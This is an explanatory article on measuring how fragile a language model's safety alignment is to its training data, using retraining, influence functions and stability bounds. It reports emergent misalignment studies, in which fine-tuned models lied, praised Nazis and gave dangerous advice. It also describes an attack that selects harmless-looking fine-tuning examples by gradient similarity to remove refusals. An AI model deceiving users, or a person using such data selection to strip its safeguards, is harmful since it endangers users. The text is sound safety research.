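# Algorithmic stability and influence functions as measures of how fragile a model's alignment is to its training data

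## What it means for alignment to be fragile to training data

An aligned language model behaves safely in the ways its developer intends. For instance, it declines to explain how to build a weapon, and it does not deceive or threaten its users. The model learned this behavior from examples, and different examples would have produced a different model. Fragility to training data is how much a specified safety behavior changes when the training data change by a specified small amount.

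A developer whose model refuses harmful requests may want to know how many training examples the refusals depend on. A few missing or mislabeled examples will hardly matter if the refusals depend on hundreds of thousands, but if they depend on only twenty, a careless edit to the dataset or a malicious contributor could undo them. A developer who lets customers train the model further on their own data also needs to know how few new examples would remove the refusals.

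Quantifying fragility requires a measurement function, which assigns one number to a trained model. For refusals, this is usually the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given test. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses a set of harmful requests called HEx-PHI, with another language model as the judge. An aligned model's attack success rate starts near zero. It typically rises sharply after further training on harmless data, and sometimes 100 examples are enough to bring it to its maximum.

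### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training software computes a loss for each example, which is high when the model predicts the example badly, and adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. The gradient gives the direction of the adjustment by listing how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes. Every example has its own gradient, which *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes as the update the model would make by training on it. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes curvature, or how quickly those slopes change as the parameters move. Curvature affects fragility because in a direction where the loss is nearly flat, a single example can move the parameters a long way before the loss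 on the other examples rises enough to counteract it.

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set, often requests paired with good answers, including refusals. Preference training instead uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's comparisons train a second model to score answers, and the developer then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a scoring model, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

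Refusal mostly comes from the stages after pretraining. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) infers that a behavior learned this way may also be sensitive to later updates. A developer who asks how fragile a model is therefore has to specify which stage's data would change, since one hundred examples are a tiny fraction of a pretraining dataset but may be a customer's entire fine-tuning set.

### Emergent misalignment

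The best-studied case of narrow data changing broad behavior is emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the assistant did not warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

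Betley's team also trained two kinds of control model. They trained one on secure code written in response to the same requests, and the other on the same insecure code, but with the requests rewritten so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control is more informative because it shows that the flawed code alone did not cause the misalignment. Betley's team proposed that the assistant's behavior in the educational setting makes sense without malicious intent.

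How strongly the effect appears depends heavily on the test questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked after the fact, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Among 12 open models, however, only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both of two training runs. Three more showed it in one of the two runs.

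The controls are less clean than they first appeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats the educational control as a matter of degree, partly because an earlier study of open models had found models trained on it significantly more misaligned than the untuned model. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational data and got almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they added a note about preparing class materials to the same questions, the rate rose to 7.1%. For GPT-4o it was only 0.3%, and models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the educational data still write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original set, so the rewritten requests changed the broader effects of the training without removing the narrow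 habit.

Misalignment is easier to miss when good and bad data are mixed, as they would be in ordinary practice. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a blend of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when it was told to format its answers as Python strings, which resemble the coding data. A developer whose measurement function used only the standard questions would conclude that the insecure code had almost no effect.

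Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals, in which a model complies with harmful requests. An emergently misaligned model may offer harm in reply to an innocent question. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behavior that is caused by fine-tuning, appears on prompts and in content outside the training domain, and does not simply reflect lost capability. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned behavior often differed in which behaviors had changed. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers stayed near zero, so the test prompts alone did not produce the result.

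The original experiment is limited as evidence of fragility because it does not show how many of the 6,000 examples, which made up the entire fine-tuning set, were necessary. The mixing experiments suggest that far fewer can have some effect, since models trained on a blend with only 5% insecure code still misbehaved under the Python formatting instruction. Measuring how much each example matters requires other tools.

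### A guarantee, a measurement and an estimate

Bousquet and Elisseeff's *Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Performance* informally defines a learning procedure as stable if what it learns changes little when the training set changes a little. Stability theory uses the properties of a procedure to prove in advance that swapping any one example can change the result by no more than a certain amount. This is appealing for safety because the proof covers datasets nobody has collected yet, including ones an attacker might assemble. However, the proof holds only for procedures that meet its assumptions, and even a correct limit can be too loose to be useful.

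A developer can measure the effect of one training example by leaving it out, retraining the model, applying the same measurement function to both models and subtracting. The difference is the leave-one-out effect, an idea that *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) traces to the statistician John Tukey in 1958. The method needs no theory about the shape of the loss, but it requires a training run for every example. For the insecure-code set that means 6,000 runs, and more in practice, because two runs on identical data do not give identical models.

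An influence function is the rate at which a measurement changes as one example's weight in training changes slightly. The developer can estimate it from the existing model, using only gradients and the Hessian. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to modern machine learning as a way to avoid retraining. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes the same idea as adding a second copy of an example to the dataset, and reports estimates for models of up to 52 billion parameters, though these were pretrained rather than fine-tuned. Influence functions are one kind of training data attribution, which covers any method that scores training examples by their effect on a model's behavior. Some of these methods use gradients without the Hessian, and Reddy and colleagues have used one to distinguish insecure-code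 examples from secure ones with better than chance accuracy.

### Questions that are easy to confuse

A claim that a model is robust to changes in its data can mean several things, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

A claim that alignment is fragile to training data must first specify how the data changes. Removing an example tests whether the present behavior depends on it. Adding examples tests what new data could do, which is the concern with customers' fine-tuning and with deliberate poisoning. Rewriting examples changes their content but keeps the size of the dataset fixed, as Betley's team did with both of its controls. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) shows that if the effect of removing any one example is limited, the effect of replacing one is at most twice that limit. This result does not extend to a new stage of training. When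 an example is added to the original dataset, the model also trains on all the refusals already there, whereas the 100 harmless examples in a later fine-tuning run are the only data the model then trains on. A model could therefore keep its refusals after the removal of any single refusal example and still lose them in later fine-tuning.

Fragility also depends on how many examples are removed. Suppose a dataset contains two nearly identical refusals. Deleting one may change nothing, because the other teaches the same behavior, but deleting both may change a great deal. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Adding up individual influence scores misses this. The approximation assumes that the scores add up, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions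 for Group Attribution* (2026) makes clear, but this need not hold when the model is actually retrained. The sums can still be useful for ranking. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that predicted group effects tracked the real ones surprisingly well on several datasets, even where the predicted sizes were far off.

The worst case can also be much worse than the average. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples. The attack success rate was 13% when the examples were chosen at random and over 70% when they were chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. A developer worried about accidental errors might reasonably care about the random figure, but it understates the risk from an adversary who can choose the examples.

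Finally, a result may concern one particular model or the procedure that produced it. Training involves chance in the initial parameters and the order of the data, which developers fix with a number called a random seed. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that the seed can significantly alter an example's influence. Dubiński and colleagues found an extreme case when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 ten times on one dataset, changing only the seed. The data included 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, under a system prompt intended to contain their effect. When the researchers later asked the models their names under a slightly different prompt, some never answered "Hitler" and others gave that answer 90% of the time. An influence score computed on one of those models would describe that model but could not show what the same data would do on another run.

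### Where the tools came from

Influence functions grew out of the study of outliers. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, estimated that 5% to 10% of the values in a typical dataset were wrong, and wanted statistical methods that could withstand such errors. The influence curve, Hampel's central tool, shows roughly how much adding one observation with a given value changes an estimate. One of Hampel's illustrations uses ten measurements comparing two sleeping drugs. Their mean is 1.58, but it falls to 1.24 without the largest value, 4.6. The median is 1.3 with or without that value, so the difference in fragility comes from the procedure.

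*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) measures how far a fitted line or plane moves when one data point is removed. In a well-known set of US employment figures for 1947 to 1962, removing 1951 changed the fit most. The year 1956 looked most like an outlier, but removing it had less effect. How odd an example looks is therefore a poor guide to its influence, and this caution also applies to harmless-looking training text. In linear regression, unlike in neural networks, a short calculation on the full fit gives the exact effect of removing a point without refitting.

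Stability theory was developed to explain generalization, the ability of a trained model to do well on cases outside its training set. Luc Devroye, William Rogers and Terry Wagner obtained the first such results in the 1970s. Bousquet and Elisseeff built on that work to bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its expected error on new data from the same source. Harmful requests come from a different source, because people write them to find inputs on which a model fails. A model can also keep a low average error on ordinary text while it stops refusing harmful requests.

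## Measuring an example's effect by retraining

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct way to measure how much a model's refusals depend on a training example. Most of the computation goes into separating that example's effect from the variation between training runs on the same data.

### The procedure

A researcher fixes the measurement function, the change to the data and the training recipe before retraining and comparing the two models.

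The measurement function has to be chosen first because a different choice can reverse the conclusion. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on school math problems. The fine-tuned model gave far fewer harmful answers than the original on one set of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench, but more on another, BeaverTails-Intent.

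Repeated measurements of a single model also differ. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran the same tests on the same models with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal verdicts still flipped, because the software grouped the requests differently, which changed the rounding. The flips almost cancelled out, so overall rates barely changed. Random sampling of answers adds more noise. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a safe model's safety score from one evaluation typically differed by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale from its score over ten evaluations. With nine evaluations the gap was 0.9 points, which slightly understates the error because the nine were among the ten.

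Such noise can be mistaken for a real difference between training runs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, looking for runs that fit the advice equally well but stayed better aligned. The largest alignment advantage they found shrank steadily as they evaluated more answers.

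Deleting an example moves every later example up one place, which changes the batches. Setting the example's weight in the loss to zero instead leaves the others in place. Removing many examples also shortens training if the number of passes through the data stays the same. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn about this confound in comparisons of datasets of different sizes in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

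### Leave-one-out and leave-k-out effects

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat training and measurement as one function from data to a number. If *S* is a training set of *n* examples, *A* the training procedure and φ the measurement function, then

f(S) = φ(A(S)).

The leave-one-out effect of example *i* is

Δ(i) = f(S − {i}) − f(S).

Suppose φ is the attack success rate in percent. A value of Δ(i) = 0.5 then means that the model answers half a point more of the harmful requests when it trains without example *i*, so the example was protective. The leave-k-out effect extends this to a group *K* of *k* examples:

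Δ(K) = f(S − K) − f(S).

Measuring every group effect is out of the question, since a set of 6,000 examples contains almost 18 million pairs.

An example's leave-one-out effect can be a very poor guide to the effect of removing a group that includes it. In the earlier case of two duplicate refusals, suppose the attack success rate is 2% when the model trains with at least one of them and 30% when it trains with neither. Each refusal has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both raises the rate by 28 percentage points. A developer who tested them one at a time might delete both. Safety datasets contain many similar refusals, so small leave-one-out effects are weak evidence that the model's refusals are robust.

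The same thing happens gradually within a training run. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, give the example of a text about quantum computing that a language model sees early in training. If many similar texts follow, the first one matters less to the final model. Two identical examples can therefore have different effects, depending on their places in the sequence. Wang and colleagues study a version of leave-one-out that accounts for this by removing an example from one training step and keeping the rest of the sequence unchanged.

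Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, instead divide the effect of redundant examples among them. An example's Shapley value is the average change in the measurement when that example is added, taken over every order in which the dataset could be assembled one example at a time. In half of the orders, *a* comes before *b* and lowers the attack success rate by 28 points. In the other half, it comes second and changes nothing. Each example therefore has a Shapley value of 14 points, and the two values add up to the effect of the pair. But deleting *a* from the actual dataset would not change the attack success rate by 14 points. Redundancy can also still hide influential examples, since with 100 copies instead of two, each would get 0.28 points and none would stand out. Exact Shapley values also require far more retraining than leave-one-out, which Wang and colleagues give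 as the reason Shapley values are used less.

### How much safety varies between training runs

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on two general-purpose instruction datasets, from which earlier researchers had removed safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied with 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Every fine-tuned model was still clearly more harmful than the one it started from, so training randomness did not hide the damage done by an entire fine-tuning set. However, variation this large could easily hide the contribution of a single example.

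Other measurements of variation between training runs are mixed. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three recipes that train Qwen3-8B to refuse. The rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by as much as 8 points. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used three seeds and measured political preferences rather than refusals. The typical standard deviation of its agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, and preference training with DPO varied less than ordinary fine-tuning on all three models. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of one safety recipe ended with refusal rates of 20% and 40%. The gap is two responses, so it may reflect the tiny test more than the training.

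Many studies can't be used to estimate this variation. Domingues and colleagues, for example, used one seed for each of their 104 combinations of model and dataset, and they acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates leave out differences between fine-tuning runs.

The most systematic evidence comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset. They gave each model the same safety training under two seeds, which produced 150 models, and tested these on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to defeat refusals. The choice of pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in how often the models complied, the pretraining run explained 32%, and the safety-training seed explained 19%. These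 shares are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the pretraining data's share runs from 12% to 70%.

A single model's compliance rate was a poor estimate of the average for models pretrained on the same dataset. Its standard error was 3.44 points, almost as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation of the averages across datasets. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time.

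For studying the effect of training data, a rate over many prompts is a better measurement function than the response to one jailbreak. The data had a considerable effect on how often a model failed, but very little on which prompts it failed on. The correlation in which prompts two models complied with was 0.984 when they shared a pretraining run. It was 0.811 for different pretraining runs on the same data, hardly higher than the 0.779 for models with different data.

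### One model or the training procedure

Because of training randomness, f(S) is a random quantity with an average and a variance. Suppose a researcher has a method that predicts the measurement for dataset *S* to be g(S). Ilyas and Engstrom split its expected squared error into two parts:

E[(g(S) − f(S))²] = (g(S) − E[f(S)])² + Var[f(S)].

The first part is the reducible error, which is zero if the method correctly predicts the average over training runs. The second is the irreducible error, which comes from training randomness and which no method can reduce. If attack success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, even a perfect prediction of the average will typically miss the result of a new run by about 2 points.

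A researcher can eliminate the irreducible error by fixing the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other source of chance. The leave-one-out effect is then a definite number for that run. Researchers can use it to study one model, such as to find out whether a particular example caused a deployed assistant to start threatening its users. To decide whether to keep the example in the dataset for the next model, they need the training procedure's average effect over seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that researchers can also get this average from accurate single-model results by averaging them over many seeds. The ten models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on the Hitler data, where only the seed differed, show how unrepresentative a single run can be.

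Fixing the seed does not always make training reproducible, either. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found that fine-tuning did not reproduce exactly from the same seed unless the software ran in a special deterministic mode. That mode added no overhead at the scale of the experiment, but training diverged from the default path almost immediately. Chang and colleagues twice repeated the pretraining of one model from its original seed. After safety training, the correlation between models from these same-seed runs averaged 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds than to the 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. A developer who lost the pretrained model therefore could not recover it by repeating pretraining from the same seed.

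### How many training runs a small effect requires

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether leave-one-out effects can be distinguished from training randomness. They treated each effect as a distribution over possible training runs. They trained small image classifiers with and without each training image, using ten runs and five snapshots from each run, and measured the change in loss on each test image. For every pair of training and test images, they computed a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if removing the training image had no effect. Researchers conventionally require a p-value below 0.05 to call an effect statistically significant.

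When Nguyen and colleagues varied the initial parameters, the average p-value was 0.33 for a set of 150 handwritten digits and 0.69 for 500 color photographs, so most effects were indistinguishable from noise. When they fixed the initial parameters and varied only the composition of the batches, the average fell to 0.025 for the digits but only to 0.49 for the photographs. The average p-value also rose with model size. On the digits, it went from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.79 for a vision transformer. A few pairs of images showed a clear effect in run after run, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairs like these. Their datasets were tiny, but a single example should matter even less in a large one.

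Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". The effect exists, and enough runs will reveal it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give the standard formula for how many. They had spent weeks improving their training data before they repeated one configuration with three seeds and saw its accuracy on a Greek benchmark range over 7.7 points, more than any improvement they had measured. To detect a true shift of Δ when results vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, each arm of the experiment needs about

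N = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

independent runs. One arm trains with the example and the other without it. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), z₂ is 0.84.

Suppose harmful-answer rates have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. This is realistic, since the results of Chang and colleagues imply roughly 2 points from the later training seed alone. Detecting a shift of 0.1 points would then take 2 × (2.80 × 2 / 0.1)², or about 6,300 runs per arm. Giving each of 6,000 examples its own arm would take nearly 38 million runs.

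A single example's effect may be even smaller than 0.1 percentage points. If the 6,000 insecure-code examples had contributed equally and additively to GPT-4o's 20% misalignment rate, each would have added about 0.003 points.

Testing each model on more prompts reduces sampling noise but not the variation between the models themselves. With one answer to each of 440 requests and a true rate of 10%, sampling noise contributes at most about 1.4 percentage points to the standard deviation.

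Pairing the runs can save a great deal. The researcher trains both arms from the same starting model, with the same seed and data order, and computes the difference within each pair. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used this design to compare models before and after preference training with five seeds, and found that the improvement varied much less between seeds than its own size. If the results within pairs have correlation ρ, the required number of runs per arm falls by a factor of 1 − ρ. For a standard deviation of 2 points:

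| Shift to detect | Independent runs per arm | Pairs, if ρ = 0.5 | Pairs, if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 6,280 | 3,140 | 628 |
| 0.5 points | 252 | 126 | 26 |
| 1 point | 63 | 32 | 7 |

The smallest entries are rough because the formula assumes the standard deviation is known, and three runs are too few to estimate it precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three seeds, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

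How large ρ would be for a single deleted safety example is unknown. Sharing the pretrained model probably helps most. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, differences between pretraining runs accounted for about three-fifths of the variance among models with the same data, and starting both arms from the same pretrained model removes all of that variance. Reusing the pretraining seed seems nearly useless. When they fixed only the initial parameters or only the data order, the models were no more alike than models that shared neither. They also cite earlier work in which one tiny change early in training made otherwise identical runs diverge, and deleting an example is a change of this kind. A researcher should therefore estimate ρ from a pilot experiment before counting on the savings.

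### Effects that the average hides

Comparing averages can miss changes that matter for safety. Suppose a developer trains ten models on the full data, and each gives harmful answers to 2% of requests. The developer then removes one example and trains ten more models. Nine give no harmful answers, and the tenth gives them to 20% of requests. The average is 2% in both cases, but training without the example sometimes produces a dangerous model.

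Mlodozeniec and colleagues define distributional influence to cover such cases. Let *X* be the measurement after training on the full data and *Y* the measurement after training without the example. Both are random, and the influence is any chosen measure of the difference between their distributions:

- Mean influence is E(X) − E(Y), the difference between the averages.
- Variance influence is Var(Y) − Var(X), which is positive if removing the example makes training less predictable.
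- Wasserstein influence is the distance between the two distributions as a whole. For a single number such as a harmful-answer rate, the researcher sorts both sets of results from lowest to highest, pairs them off in that order and takes the root-mean-square gap.

For the ten models above, mean influence is zero. Nine of the sorted pairs differ by 2 points and one by 18, so the Wasserstein influence is 6 points.

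Mlodozeniec and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a small regression task, fitting a curve to the same few points in many training runs. At one test input, removing the point *x*₃₀ shifts the average prediction most. Removing *x*₃₁ shifts the average only modestly but makes the predictions vary far more between runs, and *x*₃₁ is the most influential point by the Wasserstein criterion. They also identify handwritten digits whose removal is predicted to change the variance of a classifier's output with little effect on the mean, and retraining confirms this. Nobody appears to have applied these criteria to refusals yet. Doing so would take many runs, because estimating a distribution, especially the probability of a rare bad outcome, requires more data than estimating an average.

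### Retraining on random subsets

Leave-one-out is wasteful because each retrained model provides information about only one example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) use every model for every example. They train many models, each on a random 70% of the training data. To estimate the influence of example *i*, they take the average result of the models trained with it and subtract the average result of the models trained without it. For a given precision, the number of training runs does not depend on *n*, whereas exact leave-one-out requires a number proportional to *n*.

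Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, about 15,000 runs would give 80% power to detect a 0.1-point effect for each of the 6,000 examples, compared with nearly 38 million runs before. The real number would be higher, because the other examples also differ between subsets, which adds variance. Testing 6,000 examples at the 5% level would also produce about 300 false positives on average if none of them had any effect.

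Subsampled influence differs slightly from leave-one-out because it measures an example's average effect when a random part of the data is missing. This is an advantage for redundant examples. With the two identical refusals, *b* is absent from 30% of the subsets, and in those subsets *a* makes the full difference of 28 points. The subsampled influence of *a* is therefore about 8 points, whereas leave-one-out gave zero. With subsets of half the data it would be 14 points, the same as the Shapley value, and Feldman and Zhang note that the two measures are closely related at that size. The drawback is that the results describe models trained on less data than the developer's actual model.

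Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on small photographs. By their error bound, this gives a typical error of at most about 3.5 percentage points in the chance of classifying a given test image correctly. That is precise enough to find the strong dependencies they sought, many of which involved unusual images. In ImageNet, a larger dataset, 1,298 of the 1,462 test images that depended strongly on any training image did so on only one. If refusals behave similarly, a single training example is most likely to matter for rare kinds of harmful request.

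Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fit a model that predicts the outcome of training on any subset of the training data. They represent a subset as a list of *n* zeros and ones, with a one for each included example. After training on many random subsets, they use linear regression to give each example a weight, so that the predicted outcome is a constant plus the weights of the included examples. They penalize the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, because they assume that a given prediction depends on relatively few examples. The outcome they predict is the margin by which the classifier preferred the correct label, which carries more information than whether it was right. For refusals, the probability that the model assigns to refusing might serve the same purpose.

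On new subsets of the same size, these simple predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average true outcome. They also revealed fragility that leave-one-out would miss. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images out of 50,000 made the classifier mislabel the image.

The obstacle to retraining is the compute it requires. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on half-size subsets, which was possible because each took 17 seconds on one processor. If a fine-tuning run took an hour, 300,000 runs would occupy a processor for 34 years. *DsDm* (2024) notes that the regression converges on the correct weights given enough training runs, but that collecting those runs takes a lot of compute.

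The linear datamodeling score, the standard test for attribution methods that need less compute, also uses random subsets. As *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) describes it, the researcher draws new random subsets, retrains on each and records the actual measurements. The method's prediction for each subset is the sum of the attribution scores of the included examples. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the measurements, so it depends only on how they rank the subsets. It is 1 when the rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

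This score has limits as a test of fragility. Because only ranks count, a method whose predictions are all ten times too large can still score 1. The subsets are random, so a good score does not show that the method can predict what happens when an adversary picks the examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues observe that the score also considers only averages, and they propose versions based on variance or Wasserstein distance. Randomness in retraining lowers even a perfect method's score, unless the researcher averages several runs for each subset.

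### Small models as proxies for large ones

Retraining thousands of times is practical only for small models, so it would help if the same data affected small and large models in the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this by training language models of several sizes on ten pretraining datasets and comparing their losses on six test sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million, although the small models took 175 times less computation. The small models' losses were informative even on tasks where those models did no better than guessing. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, took 370 times less computation, but their losses correlated poorly with those of the large models on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

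Small models also worked for attributing individual predictions, at least in image classification. Khaddaj and colleagues computed attribution scores with a gradient-based method on networks of different sizes and used them to predict the behavior of the largest one. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the attributions came from a network 1,000 times smaller. The smaller network did almost as well as the largest, but both scores are too low to show that either predicted accurately.

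It is doubtful how far these results extend to safety. The language experiments compared entire pretraining datasets and measured loss, whereas measuring fragility involves small changes to the data and behavior such as refusal. Small proxies seem especially risky for studying emergent misalignment because, among open models, Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it consistently only in very large ones. However, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility. A developer could check a proxy by making a few large changes to the fine-tuning data, such as removing a tenth of the refusals at a time, and comparing the effects on the small and large models. Similar effects would support using the proxy for other large groups of examples, but they would be weaker evidence about single examples, whose effects on the large model are too small to check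 directly.

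## Setting a limit in advance with stability bounds

Stability bounds, which are proved in advance, limit the effect of every change of a given size to the training data, whereas retraining shows only the effects of the changes a researcher tests. The proofs rely on assumptions that suit simple models much better than large neural networks, and most known bounds are too loose to certify an aligned model.

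### Uniform stability and its weaker versions

Let *S* and *S′* be training sets of *n* examples that differ in one example, and let ℓ(A(S); z) be the loss on input *z* of the model that procedure *A* produces from *S*. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, call *A* uniformly stable with constant *s* if

E[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] ≤ s

for every such pair of datasets and every input *z*. The average E is over training randomness only. The datasets and the input are worst cases, so the limit holds even if an attacker picks the replacement example. It also holds for inputs unlike the training data, such as a new kind of harmful request paired with a refusal.

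If the stability constant is *s*, replacing *k* examples can change the loss by at most *ks*. When losses lie between 0 and 1, a constant of 0.01 gives no protection against an attacker who controls 100 examples, because the bound then covers the full range of the loss. The constant also limits only an average over training runs, so a small value does not rule out a rare bad run.

Average-case versions of stability are easier to prove. *Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses on-average stability, which assumes that the dataset and the replacement example are drawn at random from the same source. It therefore does not cover an example chosen by an attacker. *Stable Policy Learning* (2026) defines welfare stability, which limits how much one observation can change the overall value of a learned decision rule, though individual predictions may change more. Welfare stability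 is closer to what a developer measures with an attack success rate, since both are averages over many cases.

Uniform stability limits the gap between training and test loss because both can be written as expected losses on the same example. Suppose *S* contains the example *z*, and *S′* is the same dataset with *z* replaced by a new example *z′*. The expected training loss is the expected loss on *z* of the model trained on *S*. Since *z* and *z′* come from the same source, swapping them doesn't change this value, so it is also the expected loss on *z′* of the model trained on *S′*. The expected test loss is the expected loss on *z′* of the model trained on *S*. The two models' training sets differ in only one example, so their expected losses on *z′* differ by at most *s*.

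The constant *s* is a more useful measure of fragility than this consequence, because it is not restricted to inputs from the same source as the training data.

### Bounds for gradient descent

Hardt and colleagues derive *s* for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly picks a training example and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers its loss. Their proof compares two runs, one on *S* and one on *S′*, that start from the same parameters and pick examples in the same order. The runs are identical until they reach the example that differs. A step on that example can increase the distance between their parameters by at most 2αL, where α is the step size and *L* is the greatest length a gradient can have. How steps on the shared examples change this distance depends on the shape of the loss.

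If the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, a sufficiently small step on a shared example never moves the runs further apart. SGD picks the differing example with probability 1/n at each step, so the expected distance between the runs after *T* steps is at most 2L/n times the sum of the step sizes. A distance *d* between two models changes the loss on any input by at most *Ld*. Multiplying the two gives

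s ≤ (2L²/n) × (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

Longer training thus weakens the guarantee. Regularization removes this problem by adding a penalty of γ/2 times the squared length of the parameter vector. The loss then curves upward by at least γ in every direction, and each shared step pulls the runs closer together. For small constant steps, the limit becomes

s ≤ 2L²/(γn),

no matter how long training lasts. Bousquet and Elisseeff had already shown that the exact solution of such a problem is uniformly stable. Hardt and colleagues extended the guarantee to the approximate solution that SGD reaches. A stronger penalty makes the model more stable, but it also keeps the parameters closer to zero and so makes the training data harder to fit.

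The loss of a neural network is not convex. Two slightly different models can then move further apart even when they train on the same example, and each shared step can multiply the distance between them by 1 + αβ. Here β is the smoothness constant, which limits how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. To contain this growth, Hardt and colleagues require the step size at step *t* to be no larger than c/t for some constant *c*. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that

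s ≤ (1 + 1/(βc)) / (n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(βc + 1)) × T^(βc/(βc + 1)).

The product βc determines how quickly the limit grows with the length of training, *T*. When βc is 1, the limit grows with the square root of *T*, and when βc is large, it grows almost in proportion to *T*.

Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 examples for 30,000 steps, or three passes through the data, with a smoothness of 10 and a step size of 0.1/t at step t. Then βc = 1, and the limit is 2/9,999 × √(0.2L²) × √30,000. If no gradient is longer than 10, the limit is about 0.155, and replacing seven examples would push it above 1. If gradients can be as long as 100, the limit for a single example is already 1.55, which rules out nothing because losses between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1.

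The 0.155 has two nearly equal parts. SGD has a 7.75% chance of using the differing example within the first 775 steps, while the steps are still large, and the proof assumes the worst possible change in those runs. In all other runs, the remaining steps are so small that the loss can change by only about 0.077.

The table compares the bounds for 10,000 examples and gradients no longer than 10.

| Loss | Step size | Limit on *s* |
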